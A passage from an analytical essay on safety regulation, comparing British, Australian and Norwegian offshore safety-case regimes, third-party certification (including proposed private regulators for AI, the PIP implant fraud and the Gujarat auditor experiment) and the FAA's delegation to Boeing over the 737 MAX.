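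The Department of Energy's offshore safety staff transferred to HSE on 1 April 1991 and formed the core of its new division, according to Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament. In Britain, the regulator, its staffing, the rules and companies' attitudes all changed at once, so it is hard to say how much of any later improvement came from acceptance.

### How Britain accepts a safety case

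The current rules are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, which replaced earlier versions from 1992 and 2005. A company planning a production platform first sends the regulator an outline of the design, early enough to act on any comments. It must then submit the full safety case at least six months before operation starts. The owner of a mobile drilling rig must submit one at least three months before moving the rig into position to work in British waters. The regulator must explicitly accept the safety case before the installation can operate, so a late decision keeps it idle.

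The safety case must show that the company has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed how likely and how serious each is, and chosen suitable measures to control it. It must also show that the company's management, including its supervision of contractors, will keep those measures working. For a platform like Piper Alpha, the operator would have to explain how long the living quarters could withstand a gas fire, what would stop the flow from neighbouring platforms, and how people would escape if helicopters could not land. An independent verifier separately examines the safety-critical equipment.

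*An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (HSE, 1995) describes how HSE staff judged the first safety cases. Specialists usually discussed a concern informally with the company first, and sent a written "issue note" if that did not resolve it. A level 1 note meant that HSE could not accept the case until the company had resolved the problem, and a level 2 note meant that the problem might prevent acceptance. Lower levels covered requests for information and progress reports. A case manager then recommended a decision to senior managers, who made the decision and notified the company and the workforce's representatives. The specialists' findings also went into an inspection plan for the installation, so inspectors could later check whether the company had kept its promises.

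In law, acceptance means HSE agrees that the approach in the document could control the risks if the company follows it. It does not certify that the platform is safe. The company keeps its legal duties and commits an offence if it fails to follow the safety procedures in its accepted case, unless following them would have been dangerous and it had no time to revise them. HSE commits no offence if it fails in its own duties under the regulations.

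A company must revise the safety case when the installation changes materially, for instance when it moves a platform to a new location. The revision has no effect until the regulator accepts it. The company must also review the whole case at least every five years and send the regulator a summary. The review leads to a new acceptance decision only if it produces a material change. The regulator can demand revisions at any time, and if it finds them unacceptable it can suspend the safety case, which makes further operation illegal.

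The rules for wells are different. A company must normally notify the regulator 21 days before drilling and may not begin if the regulator objects, but it does not need the regulator's approval. Under the regulations, no well operation counts as a material change to the safety case. The acceptance rules are therefore stricter for the installation and its management than for the individual well, although the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 began in a well.

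### Australia and Norway

In Australia, too, an offshore facility cannot operate until the regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), has accepted its safety case. Industry levies fund NOPSEMA. The Australian system differs from Britain's mainly in timing.

| | Britain | Australia | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision before operation | Regulator accepts the safety case | Regulator accepts the safety case | Regulator consents to the activity but does not accept a safety case |
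| Timing | Company submits a production case at least six months ahead | Regulator has 90 days to decide on a new case or explain why it needs longer | Company applies before each major stage |
| Later decisions | Acceptance of material changes; company reviews the case every five years | Acceptance of major revisions, and of a revised case at least every five years | New consent for major changes or for use beyond the planned lifetime |

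Australia's system is formally stricter than Britain's because companies must persuade the regulator to accept their safety case again every five years. A British company that finds nothing materially wrong with its safety case just sends in a summary.

Norway introduced internal control offshore in the 1980s. Companies have to establish that they meet the law, and the regulator, now called Havtil, supervises the systems they use to do so. Companies, unions and the state also discuss safety policy together. Preben Lindøe's chapter in the collection edited by Le Coze and Journé presents this three-way system as a key to governing offshore risk.

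Norwegian companies still need Havtil's consent before drilling an exploration well or starting up a new platform, so Norway does not leave everything to self-assessment. Havtil decides whether the company seems able to carry out the activity within the law, without approving its analysis, whereas the British regulator decides whether the safety case makes a convincing argument that the risks are under control. Norway's auditor general criticised the regulator in 2019 for failing to make sure that companies had corrected problems it had found. This is a serious weakness in any system that depends on supervision, but requiring acceptance would not fix it, because companies can also neglect problems after the regulator has accepted a case.

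### What acceptance has achieved

HSE's 1995 evaluation is the most direct evidence of what inspectors' questions achieved. Companies had submitted 216 safety cases for existing installations by November 1993. By the end of March 1995, HSE had sent 588 issue notes at the two levels that could block acceptance, 13 of them at level 1. In a sample of cases, about 10 per cent of notes led to tangible safety improvements, 45 per cent led the company to clarify its argument, and 45 per cent produced extra information. If the sample was typical, about 60 of the 588 notes changed something on an installation or how people ran it.

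Some of these changes were large. One company replaced six mooring lines on a floating production platform, another agreed to add heat protection along the route to the lifeboats, and the owner of a drilling rig withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig in Britain. The major changes cost between about £10,000 and £8 million. This is good evidence that an outside reader can find real problems in a safety case that a company was willing to submit, but weaker evidence that acceptance was necessary, because inspectors with the power to stop work might have obtained the same changes under supervised self-assessment.

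HSE also argued that the indirect effect could be at least as large as the direct one, since companies prepare their safety cases more carefully when they know experts will read them. Interviews with 78 managers gave this some support. Nine of the 21 companies that ran installations said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management, and one manager said they had forced the company back to first principles. But 10 of the other 12 mainly credited Cullen's report, and companies may also have learned from writing the cases, which they would also have to do under supervised self-assessment. The interviews are therefore evidence against the fear that acceptance made British companies careless, but they do not show that it made them more careful than another demanding system would have.

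HSE then used figures in 13 of the safety cases to estimate how much the planned improvements would reduce risk. Expected deaths across the 13 installations fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a fall of about 70 per cent. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction, and the other ten installations together accounted for only about half a death a year. The figures came from the companies' own models, and the sample included only installations whose safety cases contained enough numbers to analyse. HSE acknowledged that new technology and other laws had probably contributed to the reduction. The result suggests that examining the oldest platforms closely reduces risk the most.

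Later official reviews contain less evidence about accidents. Burger (2019), in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, asked whether a safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards. Twenty of 21 respondents from companies and trade bodies agreed, along with 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 HSE inspectors. One company disagreed, complaining that a safety case is something "that few people read". HSE relied on this evidence in its review, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2020), to conclude that the system was still the most effective approach. But people who have built their careers around safety cases can judge more reliably whether a system is workable than whether it prevents rare disasters. Respondents did not think the 2015 changes had made workers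 safer.

### Leaks, injuries and the comparison with America

Hydrocarbon releases, which are leaks of oil or gas, are a more useful measure because they happen often and any large one could start another Piper Alpha. British companies reported roughly 200 or more a year in the 1990s. *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026), from the industry's trade body OEUK, gives 92 for 2024 and 67 for 2025. Releases classed as significant fell from 27 to 19, which could be chance, and neither year had a major one. OEUK's figures are unofficial and unvalidated, but the official ones are slow to appear. HSE did not publish its *Annual offshore statistics and regulatory activity report 2024* (2026) until April 2026.

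The long decline in leaks is encouraging but hard to interpret, partly because British oil and gas production has also fallen by about three-quarters since its peak in 1999. Counting leaks per barrel could make the record look flat. Counting them per installation would take into account that an old platform with many pipe joints can leak whether it produces a lot or a little. Reporting rules have also changed. Even a perfectly measured fall would not show whether acceptance, inspections, better valves or the closure of old platforms caused it.

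Injury figures are weak evidence about the effect of acceptance, because a safety case about explosions may do little to stop someone slipping on a staircase. OEUK's *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025) reports that 2024 was the fifth year in a row without a major release, but personal injury rates rose, with slips, trips and falls the most common cause. Australia had no offshore deaths in 2025 and injury rates near their lowest in five years, according to NOPSEMA (2026).

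The best-known international comparison comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which President Obama set up after an explosion on the rig killed 11 people and released more than four million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report—2* summarises the commission's chart of deaths per 100 million hours worked. The death rate in American waters was five times the rate in European waters between 2004 and 2009, according to the drilling contractors' association. It was nearly four times as high according to oil producers' figures for the same years, and eight times as high between 2007 and 2009 according to figures from an international forum of regulators.

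Differences between companies probably do not explain all of these large gaps, because many of the same companies worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Underreporting is unlikely to explain them either. Oceana (2019), an environmental campaign group, notes that America had the highest reported death rate among comparable countries but the lowest number of reported injuries. Companies can hide an injury much more easily than a death, so the death rates are more reliable. But a death rate mostly reflects falls, lifting accidents and transport, and so few people die in a three-year period that one bad accident can change the ratio.

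The comparison also cannot settle the argument about acceptance because "Europe" includes both Britain, which accepts safety cases, and Norway, which does not. If European waters were safer because of their regulation, the cause may be something the two countries share, such as making companies justify their own methods instead of following detailed rules. American officials also approved companies' plans in advance. They approved BP's plan for closing the Deepwater Horizon's well a few days before the explosion, on the same day that the company applied, without the close examination that the argument for acceptance assumes.

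According to HSE, a British review led by Geoffrey Maitland after the disaster concluded that Britain's system was robust and already had important features that the American one lacked. The reviewers understood both systems and their judgement is reasonable, but it does not measure the effect of acceptance either.

### The objections

The most common complaint is that acceptance takes too long. HSE planned to finish assessing 118 existing installations by March 1995 but finished only 92, although the law allowed the installations to keep operating until that November. England's Building Safety Regulator has since had worse delays with tall residential buildings. Supporters reply that deadlines like Australia's limit the problem, and that delays postpone oil production rather than lose it, since the oil stays in the ground. British companies must act at once if an activity significantly raises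 the risk of a major accident, and tell the regulator within 24 hours, so urgent precautions need not wait for acceptance, though planned improvements may still have to.

Timing also weakens one of the arguments for acceptance. HSE complained in 1995 that some design safety cases had arrived too late for its comments to have much effect. A design becomes more expensive to change as it gains the detail needed to examine it properly. Britain now asks only for an outline at the design stage, which helps catch obvious mistakes. But the decision that can legally stop the installation from operating still comes after the company has spent most of the money, when it is hardest to refuse.

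Another objection is that acceptance creates false reassurance. Of the 1,102 offshore workers who answered HSE's survey, 72 per cent felt more confident because every installation would need an accepted safety case. More than one in five believed that HSE was responsible for producing the cases. Shell's Brent Bravo platform had an accepted safety case when a gas release killed two men there in 2003. The company had left a temporary patch on a leaking pipe. HSE inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007 and found poorly maintained equipment on many of them.

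Regulators can also accept plans carelessly. In 2009 the Montara well off Australia leaked oil and gas for ten weeks. An official inquiry concluded that the responsible Northern Territory department should not have approved the drilling programme, because the programme fell short of sensible oilfield practice. NOPSEMA's predecessor handled safety cases for facilities but did not approve wells. The usual reply is that inspections must follow acceptance, as they do in Britain, and that the people who decide must be able to judge the technical argument. This is correct, but it means a government cannot save money on inspectors by relying on acceptance.

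One objection is that the regulator becomes a part-author of the safety case. Its specialists raise a concern, the company rewrites the section, and the same specialists decide whether the new version is good enough. After an accident, they may find it hard to criticise a solution they helped to shape. Companies also learn to write for the assessor instead of the crew, and people told Burger that safety cases kept getting longer and harder to use. A regulator can reduce the problem by asking questions instead of proposing designs and by giving later reviews to different staff. It cannot remove the problem completely, because it has to explain what is wrong with a safety case to avoid wasting months of everyone's time.

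The number of formal rejections is very weak evidence of how strict the regulator is, because a company that expects to fail can withdraw, as the drilling rig's owner did, or keep making changes until it passes. By March 1995, no company had needed to ask HSE's leadership to review a refusal. Critics sometimes cite the lack of formal rejections as proof that acceptance is a rubber stamp, but the number and importance of changes made before acceptance would be better evidence.

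### The data that would settle it

Disasters are too rare to show whether acceptance works. Suppose that, without acceptance, each installation would have a disaster once in 5,000 years, and that acceptance halves the rate. With 320 installations, Britain would average about two disasters in 30 years without acceptance and one with it. The chance of having none would be about 15 per cent without acceptance and 38 per cent with it. Three decades without another Piper Alpha are therefore only modest evidence that acceptance works, even under these generous assumptions.

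The introduction of the British system offers a better test. Companies had submitted all the safety cases for existing installations by November 1993, but HSE accepted them at different times over the following two years. HSE had been collecting detailed leak reports since 1992, so a researcher could compare leaks on installations whose cases it had already accepted with leaks on those still waiting. Because companies had submitted safety cases for both groups, any difference would more closely reflect the effect of HSE's decision. The test would be imperfect because HSE did not choose the order at random and some companies made changes before acceptance.

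An experiment would be more convincing. A regulator could take changes of medium importance, require acceptance for a random half, and let companies self-assess the rest under inspection. Independent experts would then look for serious flaws without knowing which procedure each change had gone through. If 10 per cent of the self-assessed changes had a serious flaw and acceptance cut this to 5 per cent, about 430 changes in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The regulator would also need to record how long each decision took and what the companies' own reviewers had found first, since requiring acceptance could lead companies to catch fewer mistakes themselves even if the regulator caught more.

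## Certification by accredited third parties

A regulator that decides on safety cases needs people who can find the flaws in them, and such people are scarce. Third-party certification leaves the checking to specialist firms, which the operator usually chooses and pays. Supporters think competition between certifiers will improve the checking, while critics think it will mostly reward certifiers who go easy on their clients. The best evidence, from an experiment on factory pollution in India, suggests that the critics are right about the usual arrangement, but that a government can get much more honest reports by changing it.

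### The argument for private certifiers

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments make AI companies buy regulation from licensed private regulators. Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate. The government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators to achieve it. Each car company would have to hire one of them but could switch to another. A private regulator might demand data from the cars and use machine learning to find dangerous driving before it causes a crash. The government would track accidents among each regulator's clients and suspend the regulator's licence if the accident rate was too high.

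In theory, the private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on leniency, because all of them would have to achieve the same outcome. Hadfield and Clark do not expect civil servants to invent new ways of checking AI systems, but they think this competition would lead investors to pay for them. Engineers could leave AI companies and use their knowledge to start private regulators. The government could oversee five or ten private regulators instead of perhaps 1,000 companies. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so a company could satisfy several governments without going through a separate system for each.

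The scheme depends on the government being able to measure the outcome. It can count car crashes but not the biological attacks that an AI model nearly made possible. For that danger, Hadfield and Clark suggest that licensed firms try to make a model help with a weapon, and that a government panel of experts judge whether each firm's methods justify high confidence in the result. The panel would then have to judge safety arguments, the work the government hoped to hand over. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would still need its own money and technical staff. As a warning of what happens without these, they cite the credit rating agencies, which no government formally supervised before the 2008 financial crisis.

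Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adapts the idea to the companies that build the most capable models. A government commission would license private bodies, which would publish safety standards and audit each developer once a year. Developers could choose whether to join. Ball prefers this to a single government regulator because Congress might underfund the regulator, and because government agencies are slow to adopt new technology, which he thinks anyone governing AI will need to use. Lawyers, doctors and others whose professions AI threatens could also lobby the regulator to hold the technology back. He accepts that governments can hire experts, since by most accounts the British and American AI safety institutes had hired good ones.

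To persuade developers to join, Ball proposes protecting them from some lawsuits. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to defraud thousands of people, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer. Developers could still be sued if a model escaped from their own tests and caused harm, or if they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners do not compensate victims of phone fraud. He also worries that judges and juries with no special knowledge would otherwise write the first real safety standards for AI, one lawsuit at a time.

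Under this offer, victims would get nothing when the criminal has no money, and a certified developer would have less reason to do more than its certifier asks. Ball suggests a weaker version that would protect developers fully only when the damage is below some limit, such as $500 million. Above that limit, the law could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care and let victims try to prove otherwise.

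A valuable certificate also gives developers a stronger reason to look for a lenient certifier. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. A careful developer would avoid a lax certifier because another client's disaster could expose it to lawsuits. But a government may hesitate to revoke a licence when doing so would hurt so many companies at once. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it over its work for Enron, leaving four large firms to audit most of the world's biggest companies. In 2005 American prosecutors chose not to take KPMG, one of the four, to trial over illegal tax shelters, and many observers thought they feared losing another firm.

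The problem is worse when certifiers have few clients. If four certifiers shared six frontier developers, a typical certifier would have one or two clients, and losing one would cost it at least half its income. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three companies cannot support a competitive market of regulators. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such markets mathematically, also asks whether new certifiers could survive as businesses without being bought by AI companies. Certifiers might do better in areas with hundreds of clients, such as AI for hiring or banking, than at the frontier, where the dangers are greatest.

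### Verifiers on oil platforms

Britain has used private organisations to check offshore oil platforms for decades, but it has reduced their power over time. Before the Piper Alpha disaster, a platform needed a certificate of fitness from one of a few government-approved organisations, such as Lloyd's Register. In the 1990s Britain abolished the certificates and made operators set up verification schemes instead.

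An operator must now list its safety-critical equipment, meaning anything whose failure could cause a major accident or that is meant to prevent or limit one. It then appoints an independent and competent verifier, usually an engineering firm, to comment on the list and check the equipment. For a fire pump, the operator might set a standard of full water pressure within 30 seconds. The verifier would read the maintenance records, watch a test and report whether the pump met the standard. The operator must record any reservations the verifier has about the list. HSE can ask to see the verifier's findings and what the operator did about them.

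The operator chooses the verifier, pays it and can replace it. No law requires the verifier to be accredited, though many large firms are. The verifier may be a separate department of the operator's company, as long as it is independent of the people whose work it checks. The verifier only reports to the operator, and the regulator separately decides whether to accept the safety case. The arrangement would be weak if the verifier's approval were enough to start production.

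The verifier gives the company an extra check, and its records give inspectors a starting point. It does not replace the inspectors, because an operator can receive an accurate report about a faulty pump and still postpone the repair. When HSE found poorly maintained equipment on many platforms between 2004 and 2007, the operators of those platforms already had verification schemes.

### Notified bodies and the PIP implants

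Private bodies have more power over medical devices in the European Union. A manufacturer can declare for itself that a simple bandage meets the law, but it cannot sell a pacemaker or a breast implant without a certificate from a notified body. A notified body is an organisation, usually a private company, that a national authority has assessed and designated to certify devices. The authority can withdraw that designation. The manufacturer pays the notified body's fees, may choose one in any member state, and can switch to another for future work.

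The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to certify its breast implants. TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality control system and examined a design file that listed an approved medical silicone gel as the filling. PIP was filling most of the implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and employees hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. The auditors did not test the implants or inspect the company's business records. Lawyers for the patients later argued that the records would have shown that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

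The French medicines regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then more than 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, went to prison. The regulator had always had the power to inspect the factory without warning, so it bears some of the blame for the delay.

PIP was bankrupt, so patients sued TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the law then in force did not generally oblige a notified body to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. A notified body had to take all necessary steps only once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court said notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left each country to decide when patients could claim damages. German judges rejected the claim of the patient who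 had brought the case, although Germany's highest civil court held in 2020 that a notified body could in principle be liable. French courts disagreed with one another for years, until the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and in force for most purposes since 2021, corrected several of these weaknesses. Notified bodies must audit manufacturers every year and make at least one surprise visit every five years, during which they test samples of the product. A lead auditor should not normally audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Experts from the European Commission and other countries help each national authority assess its notified bodies. Manufacturers must disclose whether another notified body has already refused their application.

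These rules would have made PIP's fraud much harder to hide, since testing a single implant could have revealed the wrong gel. But the manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body. Reporters from the BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* showed how easily this could go wrong in 2012, when they invented a hip implant based on one withdrawn for harming patients and found a notified body willing to approve it. Stricter rules have made such approvals less likely, but they have also made certification slower and more expensive. Some notified bodies left the market, and the EU had to postpone its deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028 to avoid shortages. Europe therefore had the kind of delays that people usually blame on government regulators, even with private certification.

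### The Gujarat experiment

PIP is one case, so it cannot show how often certifiers miss or ignore problems because of who pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured this in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, factories there that could pollute heavily had needed a yearly report from a private auditor. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure water and air pollution.

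The system's rules included sensible safeguards. The state regulator certified auditors every two years, a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while the measurements for a typical textile plant should have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

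The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 factories under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- **Random assignment.** A factory had to use the auditor that the researchers drew for it.
- **Central payment.** The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
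- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 and the quarter above them 40,000.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also back-checked factories still audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59 per cent of the back-checks were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would look believable without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as meeting the limit.

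The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations at the factories where they could not lose the client, so the problem was not simply that Gujarat had dishonest auditors. The new rules did not stop all the lying, though. Auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the particle limit.

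Six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules were also emitting less pollution than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. (A standard deviation measures how spread out readings are.) Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that honest reports made factories cleaner only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close a factory, or ordered its electricity cut off, in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

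The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty. It depends partly on a few factories that were extremely dirty under the old rules, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the highest readings. They believe those readings were real, since the same factories had polluted heavily before. They estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

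The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory under the new rules was subject to all of them. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers. If factories could still choose their auditors, back-checks alone would be a weak deterrent, because a reputation for leniency would still attract clients.

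### From pollution to safety arguments

Anyone who doubts a pollution reading can take another one, and some claims in a safety case can be checked in the same way. At the Festus chlorine plant, a back-checker could have watched the emergency valves and seen that they did not close. PIP's gel was equally easy to test. The Gujarat results probably apply well to such claims, because the truth is easy to find and the main problem is getting someone to look for it and report it honestly.

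They carry over less well to the judgement that a whole safety argument holds. An auditor in Gujarat could get the right answer by taking a sample and having it tested in a laboratory, but a certifier of a nuclear or AI safety case may be honest and still miss the flaw. San Onofre's engineers did not know that the steam calculation was wrong, and random assignment would not have made them better at checking it. It might make certifiers worse, since a newcomer has to learn how the plant works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to understand a client.

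Paying for accuracy is also harder when experts disagree. Suppose two honest reviewers each independently find 60 per cent of the serious flaws in a safety case. The second will miss 40 per cent of the flaws that the first found, so paying the first a bonus for matching the second would often penalise good work. Certifiers might respond by reporting only obvious flaws. A fairer scheme would reward a certifier for each flaw that a panel later confirmed, and penalise it only for missing flaws that a competent reviewer should have found.

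Gujarat therefore provides strong evidence that a certifier's incentives affect what it will report, but little evidence about how well it can judge. Safety regulators need to worry about both. A certifier that depends on the operator may learn not to ask difficult questions, and then nobody could prove it had lied.

### Who should choose and pay

Most systems and proposals let the operator choose, including the two designed for AI.

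| | Who chooses the certifier | Who pays | Who checks its competence | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore verification | Operator | Operator | Operator; HSE can question the choice | Operator |
| EU notified bodies | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | National authority, with outside experts | Manufacturer or authority |
| Hadfield and Clark | Company | Company | Government, through a licence | Company or government |
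| Ball | Developer, if it joins | Left open | Government commission | Developer or commission |
| Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | Common fund | State regulator, helped by back-checks | State regulator |

Who chooses the certifier probably matters more than who pays it. If the fee is fixed by law, a certifier, like a regulator, has little to fear from annoying a client. But a certifier chosen by the operator has a reason to please the operator even when someone else pays, because it wants to be chosen again. The Gujarat trial changed who chose and who paid at once, so it does not prove that choice matters more.

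Supporters of regulatory markets could reply that a lottery destroys the competition they want, because a certifier that gets work however well it performs has no reason to invent better tests. This is a fair objection to a simple lottery, but a regulator could give more work to the certifiers that find the most confirmed flaws and stop using the worst. Certifiers would then compete to impress the regulator instead of the operator. The regulator could also limit the draw to firms that know the technology, and let an operator object to a certifier that works for its competitor.

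England already does something similar for council accounts. A central body appoints the auditors of nearly all councils and sets the scale of fees, which the councils pay. This removes much of the conflict of interest, but auditors finished only about 1 per cent of the 2022–23 audits by the deadline, partly because of low fees and a shortage of auditors. A regulator that appoints certifiers has to set fees that attract enough good ones.

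An operator can reasonably choose and pay its own certifier where a capable regulator makes the final decision, as in British offshore oil. Someone else should choose the certifier where the certificate itself permits operation or protects a company from lawsuits. This applies to Ball's scheme, although the requirement might deter some developers from joining.

A trial in a safety field could test this. There are too few full safety cases for this, but nuclear sites and medical device manufacturers produce thousands of smaller changes that need review. Researchers would randomly decide whether the operator or the regulator chose the certifier for each change and, separately, whether the operator or a common fund paid. Experts who did not know which arrangement applied would then look for serious flaws that the certifier had not reported. If certifiers reported 50 per cent of serious flaws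 when operators chose them and 65 per cent when the regulator did, the trial would need about 170 flawed changes in each of those two groups. If three in ten changes had a serious flaw, the experts would have to review more than 1,100 changes, and more if a few certifiers handled most of them.

The researchers would need real flaws to find out whether certifiers will tell a client something it does not want to hear. Planting flaws with the operator's help would be cheaper, but it would show only whether certifiers are competent. An operator has no reason to want a planted flaw hidden, so a certifier could report it without annoying anyone.

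## Boeing and the FAA: delegated certification under commercial pressure

Like the auditors in Gujarat, who depended on factories for their fees, many of the people who certify an American airliner depend on its manufacturer for their salaries. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets selected employees of companies such as Boeing approve work on its behalf. This delegation differs from self-assessment at nuclear plants because the employee's signature counts as the regulator's own. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The inquiries that followed examined delegation in unusual detail and found serious failures in it, but they also found that the FAA had made some of the worst decisions itself.

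### How the delegation works

The FAA approves an airliner in stages. A type certificate confirms that the design meets the regulations, and a production certificate confirms that the factory can keep building it correctly. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. A type certificate depends on thousands of smaller decisions, such as whether a wing can carry a certain load.

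For decades the FAA mostly appointed individual company engineers to make certification decisions, and these engineers dealt directly with FAA specialists. In 2009 Boeing moved to Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which the FAA authorises a whole unit inside the company. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing chose and supervised the unit's members. They were supposed to decide as the FAA would, but Boeing's managers controlled their pay and promotion.

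The FAA approved the unit's procedures, audited its work and could take back any task. It decided which regulations applied to a new design and issued the type certificate itself. It learned much of what it knew about a design from documents Boeing wrote, including system safety assessments. These assessments explain how a system could fail and why the risk is acceptable, and they are the closest equivalent to a safety case in aircraft certification.

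### The case for delegation

The strongest evidence for delegation is that flying became very safe while regulators relied on it. After the second crash, the FAA asked 28 specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) put the worldwide rate at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. Only one passenger had died in an accident on a US airline in more than ten years. A collision over Washington killed 67 people in 2025, but aircraft certification was not the cause. Better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed to this record, so it does not prove that delegation made flying safer, but it does show that a country can delegate heavily for decades without frequent disasters.

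The other argument is about staff. The reviewers counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit and 45 in the FAA office that oversaw it, so replacing the unit with government employees would make that office more than 30 times larger. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that ending delegation altogether would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing, compares the FAA's roughly 400 certification engineers with Boeing's more than 40,000 engineers and argues that the agency could never reproduce the company's expertise.

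These numbers are a good reason not to abolish delegation, but they do not show that the FAA must delegate the most dangerous decisions. At Elwell's average of $180,000 per employee, 50 more specialists would cost $9 million a year, far less than the price of one 737 MAX. The reviewers similarly accepted delegation, noting that most aviation authorities use it. They concluded that even extensive delegation does not make aircraft unsafe if the regulator stays properly involved, but criticized the FAA for failing to do so.

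### How MCAS passed through certification

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose pointed steeply upwards. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with older models. This software turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, vanes on the sides of the aircraft that measure the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

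Boeing applied to certify the MAX as a change to the 737, which the FAA had first approved in 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, parts of an aircraft unaffected by a change can usually keep meeting older standards. Like the American rule on changes to reactors, this rule gives companies a reason to present new features as familiar ones. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites a June 2013 email about a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older function called speed trim. Describing it this way would avoid extra certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to the plan.

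Boeing first intended MCAS for tight turns at high speed, and the system could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing rated the more serious kind of MCAS fault as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic", so its probability could be no higher than 1 in 10 million. Boeing met this limit partly by assuming a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in the conditions where the fault mattered. The probability of a fault in the system itself could then be as high as 1 in 10,000, because 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this was not a standard way of meeting the safety rule.

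In 2016, flight tests showed that the MAX also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to cover this and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far as before. In its safety argument, Boeing still assumed that pilots would react to a fault within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. If the pilot took more than nine seconds, the stabiliser would move the full 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could later activate again. One of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing kept this result from the FAA, although no rule required the company to report it.

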